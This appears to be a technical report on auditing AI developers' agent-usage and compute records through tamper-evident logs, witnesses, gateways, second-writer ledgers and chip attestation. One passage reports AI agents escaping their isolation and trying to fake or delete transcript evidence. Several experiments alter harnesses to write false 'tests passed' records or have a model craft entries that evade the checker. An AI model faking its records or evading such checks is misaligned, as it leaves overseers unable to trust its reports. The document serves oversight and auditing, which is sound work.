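The readers could compare checkpoints directly. They can also require co-signatures from several witnesses, which the companion specification *tlog cosignature* calls a quorum. Suppose there are five witnesses and every reader requires three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, which would have had to sign both versions. If readers require four signatures, any two groups share at least three witnesses, so a split view needs three dishonest witnesses.

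This works only if the readers rely on the same five witnesses. An auditor and a regulator who each chose their own would have no witnesses in common. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves open the related problem of ensuring that people reading a log's entries see the same up-to-date version as everyone else.

### The most recent entries

A hash chain alone cannot expose a change to a log's final entry, because no later hash depends on that entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the final entry. It exposed none of the forks, in which the log splits into two versions. Grouping the entries into Merkle trees exposed the changes to the final entry, and publishing the tree heads exposed the forks.

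An operator can still delete every entry after the last checkpoint that a witness holds. If witnesses receive a checkpoint every hour on the hour, the operator can delete an entry from 14:20 until 15:00. Mih therefore requires the company to declare a maximum interval between checkpoints, so that a late checkpoint serves as a warning. Mih also forbids the company to claim more protection than an ordinary log provides for entries that no witnessed checkpoint covers.

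Some of the delay arises inside the machine. A program that confirms an event before storing it can lose the evidence in a crash, and Beshane argues that no design avoids the choice between a fast reply and a durable record. His program makes the choice visible by returning a signed receipt that shows whether the record had reached the disk. Anyone who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching entry.

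For cluster jobs, the longest delay may come before a record reaches the log. Job 4103 ran for ten hours. If its record were logged only when it ended, the company would have those ten hours, plus the wait for the next checkpoint, to decide what the record should contain. Logging the start of each job as a separate entry would commit the company to a chip count within the hour.

### Who holds the signing key

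The operator signs checkpoints with a private key, and anyone who has that key can also sign a false log. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a system that seals the record of each agent run with a signature, a timestamp and a Merkle log, and concedes that the key holder can sign a false record that no later check will reveal. PunkGo protects its log from the agents it records, but Zhang does not claim that it protects the log from anyone with full control of the machine, such as its owner, who could stop PunkGo, edit its storage and rebuild the tree.

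Witnesses limit the harm that a stolen key can do. A thief can sign new checkpoints, but each one has to extend those the witnesses already hold, so the thief can add false entries but can't rewrite old ones. Since this depends on what the witnesses have kept, Mih advises them to keep every checkpoint, not just the latest. When the company changes keys, it should announce the new key in a log entry before using it, while the old key is still in force.

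On the example cluster, the people who can edit the accounting database shouldn't be able to use the signing key. Keeping the key inside a chip makes it harder to steal, but whoever controls the machine may still be able to make the chip sign false data. The auditor also needs to get the matching public key from a source other than the log, because a forger can supply a false log with a matching key. If the log uses forward-secure keys, the auditor should generate the first key and check how the company installs it.

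### Deleting personal data from a log that can't forget

Agent usage records contain material that a company may have a duty to delete, such as people's names and the text of prompts. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR can oblige a company to erase personal data, which conflicts with a log that must never lose an entry. The records can also contain secrets. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 real coding-agent sessions they examined.

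The usual way to allow deletion is to put only the hash of each record in the log and keep the record itself in ordinary storage. The company can then delete the record and leave the hash in place, so every proof still works. Hashing alone is not enough to hide a name, because if a field can hold only one of 2,000 employees' names, anyone can hash all 2,000 and see which one matches. The company should therefore add a long random number to the data before hashing it and delete that number along with the record.

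Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key. During an audit, the company can release the keys for three events in a batch of a thousand without exposing the other 997. To erase an event, the company destroys its key. But the program derives each event's key from a batch key, so the company must also destroy or replace the batch key. Otherwise, it could derive the event's key again. Whether regulators would accept this as erasure depends on the country and on what the remaining data reveal.

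Once an entry's contents are deleted, the auditor can confirm that the entry existed but not what it contained. A company should therefore hash the personal fields separately from the chip count, the times and the account. It could then erase the researcher's name from job 4102, and the auditor could still check the chip count and times behind the 352 chip-hours.

A company that deletes whole entries can use the attributes in Crosby and Wallach's tree to prove that it deleted only those its deletion rule allowed. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted about 98 percent of a log, keeping only the events from a single server, and could still prove that none of that server's events were missing. An auditor could use such a proof to check a scheduler's automatic purges.

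### Certificate Transparency, the large working example

A browser opening a secure website relies on a certificate, a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's key. If an authority issues a certificate to an impostor, it puts the site's visitors at risk. Certificate Transparency makes such mistakes visible by having certificates recorded in public Merkle-tree logs.

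A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay. Until then, the promise is the only evidence, so a short delay is valuable. Google Chrome requires static logs, a newer type, to keep the delay to one minute or less. Browsers can enforce logging by rejecting certificates that arrive without acceptable promises. According to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, certificates that relied on either of two logs Apple did not yet accept would not work on Apple devices.

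Outsiders read the logs. The company SSLMate keeps the contents of every Certificate Transparency log in a 51-terabyte database, which it uses to alert customers and used to help investigate those faulty certificates. Running a log can be fairly cheap. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that the first static log costs about $10,000 a year, according to the log's designer.

Operators also retire logs. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, planned to make its older logs read-only on 30 November 2025 and shut them down the following February. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explained that during the changeover Chrome still required one promise from an older log for each certificate, partly in case several of the new and less tested logs failed at once. Under the RFC Editor's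 standard, browsers keep the final tree head of a closed log so that nobody can add entries later. An AI developer that replaces its logging system in the middle of a quarter should likewise give the old log's last checkpoint to its witnesses.

The technology behind public certificate logs would be easier to apply to compute records than the outside monitoring. A website's owner knows which certificates the site requested and can recognise a false one in a public log. Job records are private, and no outsider knows which jobs a developer ran. Browsers can also reject an unlogged certificate, but a chip will run an unlogged job. A private log would have witnesses to verify its checkpoints and perhaps one auditor to examine its contents, but no outside monitor would read every entry as SSLMate does for certificates.

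### Is a public blockchain better than a few witnesses?

A company can publish its tree heads on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it. The ledger then serves as the witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour this method for disputes between organisations with no intermediary they both trust. Every other method they compare requires the parties to agree in advance on a timestamping authority, a log operator or a signing key.

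Cost is a minor objection to publishing tree heads on a blockchain. One study estimates that publishing one tree head per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At those rates, a quarter's 2,208 hourly checkpoints would cost about $5 or about $15,200. The study projected these fees from measured usage and did not measure any alternative without a blockchain.

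The ledger preserves whatever the company publishes, but unlike a careful witness, the contract in this design doesn't verify a consistency proof, so somebody still has to check that each tree head extends the last. The company must also declare which account on the ledger is its own, since otherwise it could publish a second history under another account. The ledger holds only hashes, so if the company loses or withholds the records, the auditor has nothing to compare with the hashes.

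A company and its auditor can easily agree on witnesses in the contract that begins an assurance engagement. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may then be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain, and that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audit. A blockchain makes more sense if the figures have to convince parties who share no trusted institution, such as rival governments.

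### What the auditor can state

Suppose the auditor has the complete log, has recomputed its tree head, and has matched it to a checkpoint that independent witnesses co-signed at noon on 1 October. The auditor can then state that the log up to that checkpoint consists of exactly these entries, in this order, and that nobody has changed, removed or inserted any of them since then. With the earlier checkpoints and the consistency proofs between them, the auditor can date each entry more closely. If the scheduler logged job 4102 when it ended at 14:30 on 2 July, and witnesses co-signed a checkpoint at 15:00, then its record has not changed since 15:00 that day. The same checks would also pass for job 4101 if the scheduler had logged it with 51 chips from the start.

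## Does an intact log show that everything was recorded?

A log can pass every integrity check and still be incomplete. If a harness never writes an entry for a tool call, no hash covers that call, and the chain, the tree head and the witnesses' signatures are the same as if the call had never happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an explicit non-goal of their agent log, which protects the events that reach the recorder but can't guarantee that all of them do. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, adds that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and commit a harmless one in its place.

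Agents have already tried to interfere with their own records. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence, and a few demonstrations of faked tool calls succeeded.

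### Two histories behind the same log

Suppose a developer states that a person approved every job its agents submitted in the third quarter. The harness log contains three jobs, each with a matching approval. The log would be identical whether the agents submitted only those three jobs or an agent also submitted a fourth, on 512 chips and without approval, that the harness did not record.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no test of the log can resolve this. They compare two possible histories, as in their proof about approvals:

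1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may leave out an action.
2. For any log in which every action complies with the policy, there is therefore another possible history with the same log and one unlogged action that broke the policy.
3. A rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. Confirming the claim would be wrong in one and rejecting it would be wrong in the other, so a sound rule, one that never gives a wrong verdict, must call the claim undecidable.

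Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim about all actions of a given kind. The claim is supported if the evidence covers every action in scope and each one complied. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

A single exception refutes the claim. Suppose the scheduler, which another team runs, has a record of the fourth job under the agent's own identity, and the complete approval log contains no approval for it. These two records refute the claim even if the harness log is lost, because no later evidence could make that job compliant. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence about every job. If part of the approval log had been lost in a storage migration, the missing approval would not refute the claim, since it might have been in the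 lost part. The auditor would then call the claim undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure.

The impossibility result requires only that a violation could occur without changing any independent record the auditor reads. Refuting a claim also requires a complete approval log and independent records that are accurate and outside the audited party's control. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the audited party never records an action it didn't take, which is doubtful for usage figures because a company might want to inflate them. Without this assumption, the log is weaker evidence, because even more histories fit the same entries.

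Whether a log can support a claim about total usage depends on whether the company might want to overstate or understate the total. Suppose a harness log adds up to 96,000 agent-hours. If nobody invented entries, the log supports a claim of at least 96,000 hours. It can't support a claim of at most 100,000, because any number of sessions might have gone unlogged. Independent evidence of another 5,000 unlogged hours would refute that claim. If someone might also have invented entries, the log establishes neither a minimum nor a maximum.

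An auditor could object that the proof is too strict, because it counts every possible history, however improbable, while an assurance engagement never offers certainty. Zhao and colleagues leave out materiality and sampling. Good evidence about change controls, for example, might persuade an auditor that nobody had disabled the harness's logging, but that evidence comes from outside the log. Further tests of the log itself, however thorough, could not establish an upper limit on how much is missing from it.

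### What agent harnesses leave out

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. Thirteen have nothing close to this. The other three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it itself, and the one that adds a checksum also computes that itself.

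A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor also found no framework that met the standard. People did not recheck these verdicts. They rechecked 33 of the study's other verdicts and agreed with the model on 26, just below the 80 percent the researchers had required in advance. The study left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

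To find out what a hash chain adds, Dai and colleagues gave one to aider, an open-source coding agent, and then altered aider to write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left a reply from the model out of the record. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never produced, saying that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

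Omissions also happen without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

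The saved records have no visible gap, but a count of the tool calls the model made would be 9 percent too low. A count of the calls that SWE-agent carried out could still be right, because it refused most of the missing ones. An auditor therefore needs to know which of the two a published figure is meant to measure. The experiments covered five harnesses, and 33 of the 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those 33 were SWE-agent's.

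Some systems claim completeness in a narrower sense. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the agent issues a receipt for every tool call and lists them all. This lets the program detect when the model invents a call or fails to mention one. But the program writes the only list, so if it fails to issue a receipt, no other record would show the missing call.

### Could a careful reader notice?

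Dai and colleagues also tested whether a reader could tell that a record was false. Five harnesses each attempted 14 coding tasks twice. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, and six came from a standard benchmark of software repairs. Three language models then read the records, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes.

Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified the software fault in 91 percent of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 percent. When the models were given only the final code, none exceeded 17 percent.

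They were much worse at detecting false records. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records, removing, rewriting or adding a passage. Sonnet flagged 49 percent of the altered records as altered, along with 5 percent of the originals. DeepSeek caught the same share but wrongly flagged 20 percent of the originals. Gemini caught 85 percent but flagged 42 percent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37 percent and flagged 10 percent of the originals.

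Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Sonnet and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet rejected seven of the 14 with a missing reply and five of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected eight with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so it rejected faithful records more often than incomplete ones.

The models also described much of their evidence as corroborated when it was only the agent's own account, overstating the corroborated share by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor can use a language model to find sessions worth investigating, but the model's approval of a log is weak evidence that the log is complete.

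### Comparing two records in both directions

A second writer is a party or system outside the first writer's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed second writers at the two points that no harness can avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model recorded every request and reply, and a monitor on the machine recorded every process start and file change. Their combined entries formed a ledger that the harness couldn't write to.

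The researchers split each harness record into small units, such as a passage of the agent's text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. A program then compared the record with the ledger in both directions. It looked for omissions, which were in the ledger but not the record, and for fabrications or rewritten passages, which were in the record but not the ledger. The researchers call the second comparison the reverse check. Each record format needed its own short set of rules, plus exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

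The record and the ledger must be checked against each other in both directions. In the aider test, looking for ledger entries in the record exposed all 14 missing replies and the reverse check exposed all 14 invented paragraphs, but neither check exposed any of the errors found by the other.

| Test | False records reported | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing false records as it ran | 28 of 28 | Not part of this test |
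| Five harnesses with DeepSeek, on records new to the program | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The test with three harnesses and GPT-5.5 is the most informative, because the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before any of the records existed. The program reported 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The comparison in the other direction correctly flagged 15 of those 84 for omissions by SWE-agent. Loose rules don't explain the lack of false alarms, because the reverse check flagged all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task.

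Somebody also has to check the ledger. Dai and colleagues asked the model's provider for its stored copies of the calls in that test, which the people who ran the experiment couldn't have changed, and all 708 matched the ledger byte for byte. When they later tested two harnesses that stream their replies, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those all matched, but there were no outside copies to check the other 158 against.

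### What the ledger missed

One of the two missed alterations changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The run ended before the harness sent that output back to the model, so the output never passed through the proxy. The other was an omission in mini-SWE-agent, a smaller relative of SWE-agent.

A proxy can also accurately record false information. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered a harness so that it replaced a failed test's output with a pass before it reached the model or the record. The proxy stored the false pass, but the monitor on the machine had stored the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. This suggests that, in a usage record, a log of model calls can't show whether the agent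 did the work it reported.

Exemptions create another gap. In the later runs, the program flagged one altered test output but discarded the finding under an exemption for shortened outputs. Someone who knows the exemptions can try to place false entries where they apply. To test this, Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and had it try to slip one false passage into each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but the 35 that repeated a genuine passage succeeded because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the passage, not how often. A one-line repair after the first 50 attempts would have stopped all of the second 50, but it also flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

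Each entry in a harness log should match one ledger entry that no other log entry has already used. Otherwise, someone could easily inflate usage totals by copying a genuine session.

The experiments covered only five harnesses, and no task lasted more than seven minutes. The researchers ran the ledger themselves, and their results assume that its operator is honest. An agent that works for days, shortens its own history and starts subagents on several machines would probably produce many more legitimate differences. The false-alarm rate in a large company could therefore be much higher than zero.

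### A gateway for agent usage

A company can use the same method for its usage figures by putting a gateway on the only route to its models. The gateway passes each request to the model and writes its own record. For a usage total, that record must include a unique identifier, the agent and user, the model version, the start and end times, and the token counts. It doesn't have to include the prompt, although a hash of the request and reply would help with matching. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs.

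The harness should store the same identifier, so that a program can match the two records call by call. In an invented quarter, the result might look like this:

| Where the call appears | Calls |
|---|---|
| Gateway and harness logs | 981,000 |
| Gateway only | 19,000 |
| Harness logs only | 4,000 |

The gateway recorded 1,000,000 calls and the harness logs contain 985,000. Of these, 19,000 appear only in the gateway's records and 4,000 only in the harness logs, so 23,000 calls have no match even though the totals differ by only 1.5 percent. The auditor should also compare tokens, because the 19,000 calls missing from the harness logs could be long ones that used far more than 1.9 percent of the tokens.

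Every unmatched call is a finding until somebody explains it. Most of the 19,000 might come from a team that never turned on its harness's log export, and the rest from replies that a harness rejected and didn't save. Some of the 4,000 might be calls that a harness logged but answered from stored results without contacting a model. If 500 of the 4,000 remain unexplained, either somebody invented them or the agents bypassed the gateway to reach a model. A bypass would be more serious, because the gateway's total would also be incomplete.

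The company and the auditor should agree on acceptable explanations before they see the results. In Dai and colleagues' test on the DeepSeek records, exemptions added after they had read the records cut the number of flagged originals from 37 to one. Those exemptions may all have been reasonable, but an auditor who accepts new explanations as findings appear could explain away a real omission.

The auditor also has to test whether the gateway is the only route. Dai and colleagues ran the GPT-5.5 tests in an isolated network where the proxy was the only way out, and no run bypassed it. In a company, the model servers should accept requests only from the gateway. The auditor can try to call a server directly, check who could have changed this rule during the quarter, and compare the servers' own request counts with the gateway's log.

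A researcher might still load a model onto research chips as an ordinary cluster job and have agents use that copy. The gateway would not record this use, but the scheduler should have a record of the job. The auditor should therefore search the scheduler records for jobs that serve models, which works only if those records are complete.

A gateway's logs support some usage figures better than others. OpenAI's figure of $600 a day is a token count multiplied by list prices, so the gateway's token counts would be direct evidence for it. The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday depends on running time, which model calls only partly show. If a harness records a session from 10:00 to 12:00 and the gateway has no calls between 10:50 and 11:58, the agent might have been running a long test or waiting for a person. To tell which, the auditor needs a record of the programs that ran on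 the agent's machine.

Speed is only a minor obstacle. The proxy in the *Hearsay* experiments added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per call. A system in *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier paper from Zhao's group, added 8.3 milliseconds because it also checked each action before allowing it.

### When one company owns the harness, the gateway and the model

In the GPT-5.5 tests, the strongest outside evidence was the model provider's copy of each call. When a developer's agents use the developer's own models, the provider is the company under audit. OpenAI's researchers, for example, use OpenAI's own Codex. If OpenAI also ran a gateway between Codex and its models, it would control all three records.

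Zhao and colleagues treat a mail gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it. This makes sense for a claim about one team's agent, but a published company-wide figure is a claim by the company, so every department belongs to the audited party. The proof applies again because the company could omit the same calls from its harness, gateway and model server logs.

An internal gateway is still worthwhile. SWE-agent's omissions were a design fault, which a gateway built by another team probably would not share. Separate administrators also make it harder for one employee to change the figure. If senior managers have no strong reason to mislead, an internal gateway may be enough to reduce the risk of a material error to an acceptable level.

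Frequent checkpoints make it somewhat harder to hide work. If witnesses receive checkpoints of the harness logs, the gateway log and the scheduler records every hour, a company that wants to hide an agent's work has to omit it from all three within the hour. It can't wait until the end of the quarter to see which total would be convenient. But a company could still plan the omission from the start, so the checkpoints don't guarantee that the records are complete.

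The most direct solution is to have an outside party, such as a specialist contractor, run the gateway. The company's staff must not be able to change the gateway's software or records. The contractor would need to keep only times, identities, token counts and hashes, although confidential prompts would still pass through the gateway. An audit firm could also run it, but would be checking its own work if it also gave the opinion on the total. Whoever runs the gateway, the auditor still has to look for models running elsewhere in the company.

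Services that agents use could also act as second writers. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system in which a service that receives a request from an agent signs a receipt with its own key. The service then encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the service's signature. In a test on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds.

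Receipts add little assurance about a developer's calls to models it runs itself, because the developer would own the service signing the receipts. They would be more useful for work that agents do on other companies' systems. Even there, a set of valid receipts may be incomplete. Figuera points out that a log operator could return 10 receipts when 20 exist, and all 10 would pass every check. An auditor could rule this out by downloading the whole log, but the log would still not show requests to services that issue no receipts. As of May 2026, no service had adopted the system.

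Another approach is to record the traffic outside the developer's computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a data centre. An outside verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer can watch the same signal through an optical splitter to make sure nothing else leaks. The verifier can later pick some hashes at random and require the developer to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

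If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has about a 96 percent chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1 percent of its records. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the traffic. But the checks cover only records whose hashes the verifier already holds, so they can't detect data that left through an unmonitored cable. Someone therefore also has to guard the building's connections.

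Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, though they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would also cover only the data centre's connections to the outside. It would capture calls from an agent on a laptop to a model in the data centre, but not calls between an agent and a model that both run there. To capture those, the verifier would need taps on the internal network too.

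A physical sensor can provide a record that doesn't pass through the developer's software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that measures the electric current a GPU draws and learns the pattern of the operator's declared work. It detected hidden training, usually within seconds, in all 188 episodes in which the researchers alternated it with declared inference, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly runs training while the monitor is learning the normal pattern, the monitor can miss later training without warning. Such a sensor might expose undeclared work on a chip, but it can't count an agent's model calls.

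A company that can't arrange an outside record can publish a narrower claim. Zhao and colleagues require a claim to specify its policy, the actions and period it covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and the decision rule. For agent usage, a company could report the tokens that listed research accounts used through a particular gateway from July to September. It would name who runs the gateway and state in advance what share of unmatched tokens would make the figure fail. If OpenAI listed the tools that its incomplete usage metrics include, an auditor could test the figures for those tools, but would need a record of usage in the remaining tools to say how much is missing.

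## What can chips and proofs of computation vouch for?

When a developer under audit runs its own harness, gateway and model servers, it produces every record of its agents' work, but its chips usually come from another company. If a chip signs a statement about the software it runs, using a key that the developer can't read, the auditor has evidence that the developer's administrators couldn't simply write themselves. Cryptographers are also working on ways to prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without relying on the machine.

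### From a factory key to a signed report

Hardware attestation identifies a chip and the software it started. For a server that writes a cluster's log, it takes five steps:

1. The manufacturer places a private key in the chip, where software can't read it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, a small program built into the hardware hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the logger, the program that writes the log. The chip combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
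3. Whoever is checking the server sends it a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. Because the number is new, the server can't pass off an old report as a current one.
5. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the expected value.

The measurement works like a hash chain. If m_{i−1} is the value so far and c_i is the next program, then:

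m_i = H(m_{i−1} || H(c_i))

Suppose the firmware, the operating system and the logger have the fingerprints 300, 41 and 88. With the toy function from the job log (multiply by 7, add the next number, keep the remainder after dividing by 997), the measurement goes from 300 to 147 to 120. A doctored logger with the fingerprint 89 would produce 121. The doctored logger couldn't hide this, because the operating system adds the logger's fingerprint to the measurement before starting the logger, and software can't reset the measurement without restarting the machine.

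The IETF's framework for remote attestation, called RATS, names the parties:

| Role | In this example |
|---|---|
| Attester | The server, whose chip signs the report |
| Endorser | The manufacturer, which vouches for the chip's key |
| Reference value provider | Whoever supplies the expected measurement, 120 |
| Verifier | Whoever checks the report |
| Relying party | The auditor, who uses the result |

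One organisation can fill several of these roles, which is a problem if the developer supplies the reference values. The developer could supply 121, and every report from the doctored logger would then match. To avoid this, the auditor can read the logger's source code, compile it and calculate the expected measurement. The build process has to produce exactly the same file each time, or the auditor's value won't match an honest server's.

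### What this adds to a log

The logger can create a signing key when it starts and have the chip include a hash of the public half in its report. If the private half never leaves the logger's protected memory, any entry signed with it came from that logger running on that chip. An administrator who changed job 4101 from 512 chips to 51 in the accounting database couldn't sign a matching log entry. Starting a different logger wouldn't help, because its measurement would be wrong. The administrator could still delete the latest entries until a witness received the next checkpoint.

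Hardware attestation can also help an auditor test change controls. Comparing a running program's hash with the deployed version covers only the day of the test. If the operating system measures every program each time it starts, and the chip signs a report every hour, the auditor has 2,208 reports for the quarter. On the example cluster, these reports would have shown that a different export program began running on 19 August. The auditor would still have had to read the code to discover that the program skipped two projects' jobs.

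### Trusted execution environments

An ordinary measurement describes the software that started, but an administrator may be able to alter a program afterwards. A trusted execution environment makes this harder by shielding code from the machine's other software, including the operating system, and encrypting its memory. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others). All three are available in server processors. Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, so a company that builds a logger for SGX now will eventually have to rebuild it.

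Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a similar protected mode since the H100. The GPU can attest to its identity and firmware, but its report doesn't list the jobs it ran or how long they took. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) noted that the mode didn't yet support jobs spread across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Without that support, the mode would be of little use for a 512-chip job like 4101.

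The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data moving between the processor and the GPU. The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at normal speed. For language-model inference on one GPU, the slowdown is usually a few percent, and it is larger for jobs that constantly move data in and out.

Developers could use these features to control which software runs as well as to record it. The online overview *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, describes a scheme that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in June 2025. A security chip measures each stage of start-up, and a key server releases decryption keys only if the measurement matches. An auditor could use the key server's log as a list of approved machines and their software. Anthropic and Pattern Labs called the scheme a sketch of early research. For now, noze concludes, the log is the evidence that companies can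 show an auditor from live systems, but Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't log model calls by default.

### Workload certificates

A workload certificate, a signed summary of what a chip ran, would fill the gap in today's GPU reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such certificates in a plan for checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI. The chips would record traces of their activity, and a verifier would analyse them without exposing the developer's secrets.

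For job 4102, each of the 64 chips might sign a certificate with its identity, the start and end times, the number of operations, and hashes of the program and the model. The scheduler record has no operation count, so an auditor calculating the compute metric that Chan and colleagues proposed could take the count from the certificates instead of estimating it from chip-hours.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several components that could support such reporting, including secure meters, clocks and monotonic counters, which can only go up. If a counter numbers a chip's certificates and the developer hands over numbers 1 to 40 and 42 to 90, the auditor knows that number 41 is missing. The auditor could also request a fresh signed reading of the counter from the chip, to check for certificates after number 90. Certificates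 from every chip could then feed into a total for the whole cluster.

Some of the security features that certificates would need are already common, such as secure boot, which stops a chip from starting unapproved software. But even with trustworthy system software, a verifier has to work out what the workload's code does and where the model and data are, although the developer may have disguised them. Baker and colleagues list this central step as an open research problem. A hash can show that two jobs ran the same program, but not whether the program was evaluating a model or training one, so someone still has to examine the code before accepting job 4102's "evaluations" label.

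### A second processor beside the AI chip

Petrie and colleagues propose moving the checking to a separate "guarantee processor" placed between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor could read all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip, as well as part of the chip's internal state. Both chips would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tried to open it, a self-contained circuit would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

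Guarantee processors could combine their readings to let a developer prove, without revealing the exact number, that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations to train. An auditor could use the same method to check a quarterly total while keeping individual jobs secret.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking training runs above a certain size. The chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between could set these rules. Assurance practitioners need only the reporting function, but they also need to know who can change the firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processors might have to install an update every three months or so to keep working, and a mid-quarter update could change how they count operations.

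Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and strong enough to resist governments. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules.

| Mechanism | In shipped chips | Only a design |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Reports on a chip's identity and start-up software | Reports on everything the chip later ran |
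| Trusted execution environments | Intel and AMD server processors, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Versions that withstand an owner with physical access |
| Workload certificates | Some supporting features, such as secure boot | The certificates, and a reliable way to check a disguised workload |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Related encryption and attestation features | The guarantee processor in its enclosure |

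### Genuine reports about unreliable records

A correct measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program's output is true. SWE-agent left tool calls out of its records while running exactly as written, so with hardware attestation, every one of those runs would have had the expected measurement. A logger that copies a project label from the scheduler will sign "evaluations" if the researcher typed that. The measurement also stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug in the logger after it starts.

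Collecting data closer to where the computation happens helps with some of these problems. A meter in the chip can count operations without relying on the scheduler, and the auditor can compare its count with the scheduler's records. A meter can't record what a job was for, so labels of a job's purpose will always need other evidence.

A signed report is also only as reliable as the chip's manufacturer, whose staff could issue certificates for false keys or leave a hidden way into the chip. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that hardware attestation moves trust to the manufacturer's keys and firmware and ties users to particular chips. For most audits of American companies, trusting Intel or Nvidia seems reasonable, since neither has an obvious motive to falsify a customer's usage figures. Rival governments might not accept a report that depends on that trust. The report is also weaker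 evidence if the developer designs its own AI chips, as Google does, because the audited company is then vouching for its own chips. One possible check is to scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the published design, though Baker and colleagues count this among the open problems.

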